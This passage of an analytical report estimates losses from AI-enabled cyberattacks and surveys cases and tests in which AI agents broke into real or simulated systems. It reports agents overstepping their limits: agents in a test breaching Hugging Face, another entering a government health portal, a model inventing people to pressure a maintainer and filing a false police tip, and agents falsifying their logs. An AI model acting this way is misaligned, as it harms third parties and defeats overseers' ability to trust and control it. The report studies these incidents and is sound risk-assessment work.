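Another approach is to estimate what all cybercrime costs in a year and how much AI might add. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, compared 27 estimates that ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Twenty of these were the report's own calculations from other people's data.

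Much of the spread in estimates of worldwide losses comes from a few assumptions. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, and losses in other countries are proportional to GDP, the world total is about $630 billion. If they report 90%, it is about $70 billion. The two highest totals, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion (about 22% of world GDP), come from models that the research institute RAND published in 2018. Two of RAND's three models don't include the probability of an attack, so they measure what attackers could destroy if every attack succeeded. The third assumes that every business in a sector loses the same share of revenue as the businesses in a database of unusually costly incidents.

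Lukosiute and colleagues build their own estimate from three parts. For businesses, they start with a UK government survey in which 43% of firms had a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost an average of £8,260. Multiplying these figures gives about $726 per firm. They multiply that by three to cover each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is about $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

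An estimate based on a survey of about 10,000 American adults puts losses to individuals at another $200 billion. Spending on defence adds $100 billion, half of the world's cybersecurity spending, assuming the other half pays for responding to incidents. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Lukosiute and colleagues admit that some of these steps are little better than guesses. The factor of three is a subjective judgement, and the UK survey has cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, so one very large employer could shift the average. The calculation for individuals assumes that the survey covers 30% of cybercrime against them. The report also gives a newer share of 14%, which would raise individuals' losses to about $440 billion and the total to roughly $740 billion, still inside the interval. $500 billion seems reasonable as an order-of-magnitude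 estimate, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses it as a baseline for AI risk.

The total is a poor baseline for attacks on infrastructure. Two-fifths of it is money that individuals lose, much of it through fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude revenue lost to business interruption, the public's loss of access to services, and deaths, so their total would leave out most of the Jaguar Land Rover loss and most of the harm from a blackout.

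By this estimate, AI would have to add relatively little to cybercrime losses to reach some developers' thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's original policy referred to a similar level before the company dropped the number. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion, and a rise of only 0.2% would add $1 billion, the amount in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Criminals could cause increases of this size by doing what they already do somewhat faster. It is less clear whether such a rise would count, because companies' frameworks are usually written for a single large event, and this harm would be spread over many small ones.

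Lukosiute and colleagues also argue that a $100 billion rise would not be visible in the data, because the interval for total losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The rise would double the total at the lower bound but add only a tenth at the upper bound. This argument is a little too strong, because repeating the same survey every year can reveal a trend even when its estimate of the level is wrong. But losses are heavy-tailed, so the yearly averages fluctuate widely, and even a real increase could come from new kinds of fraud or better reporting rather than AI. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and changes in whom fraud gangs hire, and asking a standing panel of experts to judge how much AI is helping attackers.

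### Pricing a blackout nobody attacked

Attacks have caused very few blackouts, but an analyst can estimate the severity of a grid attack from the many blackouts caused by storms and equipment failures. A household without power suffers in much the same way whatever the cause. The usual measure is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each unit of electricity that the grid fails to supply. Texas planned to use it to weigh investments in a more reliable grid, according to Utility Dive.

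The Texas figures come from surveys. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) measured how much households would pay to avoid an outage and what one would cost businesses, then weighted the answers by type of customer. For a one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon without warning, the average is $35,685 per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to Sergici's presentation of the results, *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*. Advance warning lowers the average. Before the survey, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had reported planning runs that used values from $5,000 to $30,000 per MWh (ERCOT, 2023).

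Longer outages often cost less per MWh, because part of the damage, such as a spoiled production run, happens at the start. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses $10,000 to $15,000 per MWh for outages of 8 to 16 hours to estimate the cost of a hypothetical blackout involving AI.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 allows a rough check of the method. Investigators traced it to a voltage surge, not a cyberattack. Spain was using about 25,000 megawatts when the grid failed. If supply came back evenly over 16 hours, about 200,000 MWh was not delivered, which would be worth $2 billion to $3 billion at those rates. The Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated the loss at €1.6 billion, and analysts at the bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. For an outage of less than a day, the method gives a loss of roughly the right size, even with values from another country.

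The value of lost load is much less accurate for Texas in February 2021. During a winter storm, the grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts over nearly three days. If the cuts averaged 14,000 megawatts for 70 hours, customers went without about 1 million MWh. That electricity is worth $10 billion to $15 billion at the rates for long outages and about $36 billion at the one-hour rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated total losses of $80 billion to $130 billion. Some of the difference is damage that the storm would have done anyway, but the cold also made the outage far more harmful, as pipes froze and burst in unheated homes. The value of lost load also excludes deaths, and the state counted 246 from the storm.

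Economists have studied short outages far more than long ones, which makes losses from the worst attacks harder to estimate. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid* equates $100 billion of damage with a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. At average American consumption, that many people would use about 23 million MWh in a week. Valuing the lost electricity at $10,000 per MWh would put the cost of the same blackout at about $230 billion.

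Focusing on a single famous blackout can also lead readers to overlook the cost of ordinary ones. *Power Grid Cybersecurity* (2025) gives a cost of up to $6 billion for the 2003 North American blackout, and at least $119 billion a year for all power disturbances in the United States.

The same method can be used to estimate the cost of the attack that cut power to about 250,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. If each of them would have used half a kilowatt and the outage lasted six hours, the grid failed to supply 750 MWh. At $10,000 to $15,000 per MWh, the loss was about $8 million to $11 million, roughly what Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown cost the British economy every few hours. Ukrainian customers would probably have placed a lower value on the lost electricity.

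An analyst who uses a severity figure from an accident still has to adjust it for what an attacker can do. Attackers can delay the recovery by wiping the computers that engineers need to restart the grid. They can also choose when to strike, and in Poland they chose a day of frost and snowstorms, when losing heat would have done the most harm. The utility's costs for repairs and new equipment are in addition to the value of lost load.

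## Cases in which AI agents reached real systems

The counts and losses described so far come from human attackers and from accidents. AI agents have also broken into working computer systems since at least September 2025, some on a person's instructions and others during tests that went wrong. No agent has stopped a physical service, such as a water supply or a railway, in any published case. At the end of August 2026, Reuters reported no damage from the incidents that AI laboratories had disclosed.

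The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Model's developer | Type | Target | Infrastructure? | Furthest point reached | Recorded loss | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Directed | About 30 organisations | A few, such as chemical makers | Private data at a handful of them | No figure published | Anthropic noticed that month and disclosed in November |
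| January 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Directed | Water utility in Monterrey | Yes | Login page of a server linked to the plant's controls | No effect on the plant | Public in May |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorised | Three organisations | None named | Inside their systems | None reported | Public on 30 July; two victims had not noticed |
| May 2026 | Google | Unauthorised | Three companies | None named | Inside their systems | None reported | Public by the autumn |
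| June 2026 | OpenAI | Unauthorised | Medicare statistics portal | Health agency, but not a system for treating patients | Internal files | No outage; response not priced | Found after 54 days, owner told after 84, public after 14 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Unauthorised | US government websites | Government | Probing | None reported | Public in September |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Unauthorised | Hugging Face | No | Administrator-level access to some production servers | Clean-up, not priced | Victim noticed within days; source known on 20 July |
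| October 2026 | Not named | Directed | Chainalysis | No | Names and email addresses of users | Data theft, not priced | Public on 30 October |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek | Directed | European telecoms provider and 13 affiliates | Yes | Millions of patient records | Data theft, not priced | A researcher found it after more than two weeks of activity |
| December 2026 | Not named | Operator unknown | Perplexity and two other companies | No | Cloud credentials at two companies | None reported | Public in December |

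### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent breaks into software and retrieves a hidden string as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

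The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

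Many of these agents had a task with no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages came from those 198. OpenAI sees the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they had already figured out the strings they needed. The agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those strings. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An analyst therefore can't rule out a target just because an agent has nothing to gain from attacking it.

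The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, took full control of at least one server, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the product, but it never went live. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so tampering with its public files could have caused losses at many of them at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of such tampering.

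Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and cut off access on 13 July. Dubach, summarising the company's forensic timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions over five days. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company knew that an AI agent system was behind the attack, but not whose, and reported the break-in to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about different activity inside its network.

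Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious scanning of the internal network to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

Neither company has published the cost. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic experts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI also had to rebuild a cluster, and it delayed training runs at what it calls significant cost. Wijk and colleagues give a dollar figure only for their own investigation, which used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. "No damage" here means that no one has reported lasting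 harm. A full account of the loss would include weeks of skilled work at both companies.

The agents did cause one outage, at OpenAI itself. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, they overloaded an internal service that supplies software packages with traffic, and it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day and had rebuilt it by 8 July. The agents were using the service for their own purposes, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they were trying to bring it down. Infrastructure operators also have servers that can fail under heavy traffic, and some plants cannot run for long without those servers.

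### The Medicare portal

The Medicare agent got much less access, and the break-in took far longer to come to light. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept its access.

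Services Australia did not notice the break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching old runs for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the agency on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the warning to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

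Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in late September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint about the delay and his promise to examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone broke the law. TechRadar reports that the agent may have affected three other Australian agencies, though nobody had confirmed this.

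Clinics don't need the statistics portal to treat patients, so even a complete failure would have caused a small loss. But the agent reached a health agency because its question was about health spending, and an agent researching electricity prices might try a grid operator's website in the same way. The relevant exposure for unauthorised actions against infrastructure may therefore be the number of runs whose tasks lead the agent to an operator's systems, which could be a small share of all runs.

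### Other tests that reached outside organisations

Anthropic's cases also began with tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, and that the models entered three organisations' systems between April and July 2026. Weak passwords and unprotected services were enough to let them in, according to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

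Google had a similar problem in May, when a Gemini model in a misconfigured test environment broke into three companies. Meta has also had a case. Both cases arose in tests by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for AI companies, so an analyst who treats them as independent events may be counting the effects of one contractor's practices twice.

In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Changing a system does more harm than reading or probing it, and *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions an agent that altered a third party's database. According to Tribune Online, an Anthropic model made up an anonymous tip about a homicide and submitted it to the Philadelphia police in July. The model did not have to break into a system to do this, and large numbers of false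 reports could tie up an emergency service.

These tests differ from ordinary use in ways that affect how often agents reach real systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If that result carries over to other tasks, a rate per run from the July tests would be far too high for ChatGPT, but it might still be reasonable for a company that runs a capable model without such protections. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a single set of tasks.

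An AI agent accidentally deleted the production database at the software company PocketOS. This incident belongs in a separate count from break-ins because the agent used access it had been given. Published lists often combine the two. WitnessAI's *agentic ai security incidents* (2026), for example, covers espionage and operational destruction in the same set of seven cases. The number of accidents like the one at PocketOS should grow with the number of agents that operators use, whereas the number of break-ins during tests depends on how developers run those tests.

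### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, so a campaign like this is weak evidence of how often AI will cause outages.

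Ransomware is more relevant, because it accounts for most of the industrial stoppages with a known attacker. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that it says an agent carried out from start to finish. In November, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told CNN that he was responding to an attack on a customer. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises his account, in which agents of more than 30 types stole data and encrypted the company's entire file system within 14 minutes. He said staff took about four and a half hours to notice, by which time they had an outage. Nobody has independently verified this, and Kennedy did not name the company. If he is right, the attack caused one of the clearest losses so far, though it may not have involved infrastructure.

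A better-documented case from the same month did involve a European telecoms provider, along with 13 affiliated firms. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that Anna Pham, founder of the non-profit Malbear Labs, found a server from which someone was directing a DeepSeek model against them. The agent gained access to millions of patient records and took thousands of billing and device records. The operator mostly checked its progress and set the next goal, sometimes in a two-word message. Pham thinks the agent did more in two weeks than its operator could have done without a team. This suggests that agents can greatly increase the number of attacks one person can attempt, but it is one researcher's judgement of one campaign. The article mentions no loss of phone or internet service.

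Several other cases from late 2026 involved stolen data or credentials:

- Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes an agent that logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data.
- Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, told customers that an outsider using "offensive agentic techniques" had obtained names and email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*.
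- Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent that was after its cloud credentials, but related attacks succeeded at two other firms, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers agents that got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software. This case is hard to classify because an authorized security test can look much like an attack.

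### Water, power and transport

The Monterrey intrusion attempt remains the clearest case of an AI agent trying to get into an infrastructure operator's control systems. The wider campaign ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and exposed the personal data of millions of people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* notes that the models made known methods faster to use but produced no new techniques against industrial equipment.

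On 19 August 2026, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and two other US agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on a family of Siemens controllers that run pumps and other machinery. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* describes attackers who use AI to write attack scripts and disguise them as monitoring tools. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that, according to the agencies, AI had dramatically cut the skill and time needed to develop such tools. This is evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, but it doesn't establish that agents carried out most of the steps, so these attacks may not meet this report's definition of a directed attack.

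On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, some involving flooding or a loss of pressure, and CISA said that some water systems had issued boil-water notices. The attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. Two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack.

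Mondaq describes no role for AI in the water attacks, and a person can change a password on an exposed controller without help. An analyst should therefore add the attacks to the base rate of human attacks for now, even though they came within a month of the AI warning and involved similar equipment. They also make a count based on 2025 look low, since that year's list had only one water utility and a dam.

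No AI agent is publicly known to have entered the control systems of a power or transport company. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should still treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as near misses. His company supplies such operators, and he recommends more spending on their defences.

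The Hugging Face case is good evidence that AI agents can break into well-run production systems without being asked. Many industrial stoppages begin with a break-in to office computers, and a utility with weak passwords might have been easier to enter than Hugging Face. But the agents were looking for anything that would help with their test, and they had little reason to look for a substation. To cause a blackout, they would have had to reach a power company, get into a system it needs to keep running and then disrupt that system. The case is weak evidence of how likely those later steps are.

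### What the public record leaves out

Developers have mostly decided themselves what to disclose about unauthorised actions. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate and shared more than a thousand transcripts, but it set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The three researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. A developer that publishes a detailed account will appear to have more incidents than one that publishes nothing, so comparing developers by their published cases could penalise the more open ones.

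Many victims also fail to notice the intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it from Anthropic, and Services Australia learned from OpenAI. These cases might never have become public if the developers had not searched their own logs. Nobody can make the same search for an open model that other people run on their own computers, such as the one in the telecoms attack. The record therefore probably misses more incidents involving open models.

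Late disclosure makes counts of recent incidents too low. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. The ledger had 59 entries by 30 October 2026, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. If that delay is typical, a count made on 30 October would miss at least half of the incidents that began after 21 August. The true median is probably longer, because the calculation leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Insurers add an allowance for losses that have happened but have not been reported, and an estimate based on AI incidents needs a similar allowance.

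The records of an incident can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, so that a logged command differed from the one the agent had run. The changes were small. The volume of material was a bigger problem, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

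There is almost no information on how many runs produced these cases. Information Age quotes OpenAI as saying that its review, which found the Medicare case, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This roughly indicates the scale, but OpenAI has not said how many of those runs had internet access or how many break-ins the review found in total. The number of runs is known for controlled tests, such as the 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute.

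Even when the number of runs is known, the estimate depends on what counts as one event. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident, 700 participating agents or 17,613 recorded actions. It also involved a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and an account at another company that OpenAI does not name, so a count by victim would give at least three. Because agents that recruit one another are not independent trials, it makes most sense for an estimate of expected loss to count the whole campaign once and treat the number of victims as part of its severity.

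Most disclosures lack the details needed to judge whether an incident could happen again. In Manifold's ledger, only 24% of cases included a full account of the cause, and 12% included the exact model and version. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations, which would fill these gaps. METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, which would help to estimate severity as well as frequency. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

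### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases of AI incidents differ in size by a factor of more than 100, mostly because they count different things. Manifold's database has 59 cases, all involving harmful actions. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index by emmanuelgjr, has more than 7,000 entries, with severity labels and a column for the public ID numbers of software flaws. An exploitable flaw is not in itself a loss, so the size of this index is weak evidence of how often agents do damage. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* likewise includes an AI assistant whose insecure settings could have exposed users' data.

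The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents of scheming, such as deceiving a user or ignoring instructions, in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the number rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. People tend to post surprising behaviour, and the number may have risen partly because they were using agents more or paying closer attention. Estimating the change in the rate of incidents would require knowing how much agent use grew over the same months.

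The OECD runs an AI incidents monitor with AI-written summaries. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the breach only to an autonomous agent. It is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role. The Bureau of AI has an entry for Kennedy's story, clearly marked as unverified. These collections are useful for finding cases, but an analyst has to read each entry before counting it.

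Laws that require organisations to report incidents could eventually produce a more complete record. The Spanish case became known through a report to Spain's data protection agency, and EU law generally requires organisations to report breaches of personal data. A similar requirement might not have covered the Medicare break-in, because investigators have found no sign that the agent reached personal information.

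In the United States, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the final rules take effect. Those rules were expected in September 2026, according to an article on Mondaq. The reporting requirement should improve the count of outages, but it places the duty on the victim, who may not know about the break-in or that an AI agent was responsible.

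Laws aimed at AI developers set a high threshold for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. As enacted in 2025, it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, including a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A pipeline that restarted after a two-day stoppage might not qualify. Near misses, which make up most of the evidence on AI agents so far, would mostly not meet either law's definition.

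## Tests of how often agents overstep and how far they get

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, so an analyst can turn their results into a rate. Most of the published tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They measure either how often an agent takes unauthorised actions, as in the attack on Hugging Face, or how far it gets when told to attack. A model can overstep often and still be a weak attacker, or the reverse.

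### Unauthorised actions on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models 122 times in total and gave them open internet access so they could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

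| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents overstepped in 8% of all runs, 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model, so the per-model figures are more useful.

In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already use. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 10 runs and stopped all of them within about an hour of noticing unusual outgoing traffic. It says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because someone was vigilant.

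The nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence than nine independent cases because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. If some runs overstepped only because of those instructions, the rate at which agents overstep on their own is below 21%.

The set-up explains part of the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. OpenAI's agents were also working on unsolvable tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. AISI had not told the agents to leave live targets alone or to avoid deceiving people. The software developer Simon Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters.

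He is probably right that these conditions were necessary, but they don't fully explain why agents overstepped. According to AISI, some did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Five of the seven models also did not overstep. They may have been better behaved, or too weak to get that far.

### Unauthorised attacks in a simulation

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, in a simulation isolated from live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the classifiers.

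Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to an agent already stuck on a security task. Few everyday tasks put an agent in that position, so the rate across all of its work should be far lower.

AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still completed an attack occasionally, so vague wording can't fully explain the attacks. The model often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering those requests could have stopped some of the attacks, which suggests that the attack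 rate in real use depends on how closely operators supervise their agents.

The 8% figure from July counts any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while the later 29.2% counts only completed attacks, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Whether an attack is completed also depends on how the simulated people respond. The simulated reviewer accepted malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July rejected it.

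The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it expects someone to grade its conduct. Agents can work out a good deal about their surroundings. In another experiment, AISI found that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name.

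OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out less flattering results from independent testers, though the system card includes them.

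Both rankings may be correct. The Codex tasks come from everyday software work, while AISI recreated circumstances in which earlier models had failed. Astra may misbehave less in ordinary work and still do more harm when it gets stuck, partly because it is skilled enough to finish an attack that a weaker model would abandon. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. An estimate of unauthorised actions therefore needs separate rates for different kinds of task.

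### Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI measures how well an agent can attack by giving it a target inside a range and letting it work alone. The table lists results for three ranges.

| Range | Model | Published | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
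| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network, with a weakness that AISI planted. AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attempts a month later.

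A ransomware gang can do a lot of damage without completing all 32 steps. The share of finished runs could therefore understate the risk from attacks that stop production through office computers, as at Jaguar Land Rover.

Tests of single skills can overstate how far an agent would get in a long attack, which gives it many chances to fail. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws in software, but completed the full cyber range in only 20% of its attempts.

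AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network with no deliberately planted way in and a design that had been through a security review. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

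The agents started without a login and had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. An infrastructure fault cut one run short.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median price, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000, which a successful ransomware gang could easily afford, so computing costs alone would do little to limit the number of attempts. But a criminal can't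 simply buy the version AISI tested, because OpenAI's public versions have the safeguards that AISI removed.

Several features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-run real network. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start, so AISI treats the results as attacks from inside the network. Help Net Security also reports that a Windows password protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and no security team was watching. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

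Other testers have been more cautious about what agents can do. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test networks published in June, found that the leading systems could complete part of a realistic attack but were not yet reliable from start to finish. That conclusion predates both Astra models. Irregular, the contractor whose tests had led to some of the earlier incidents, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

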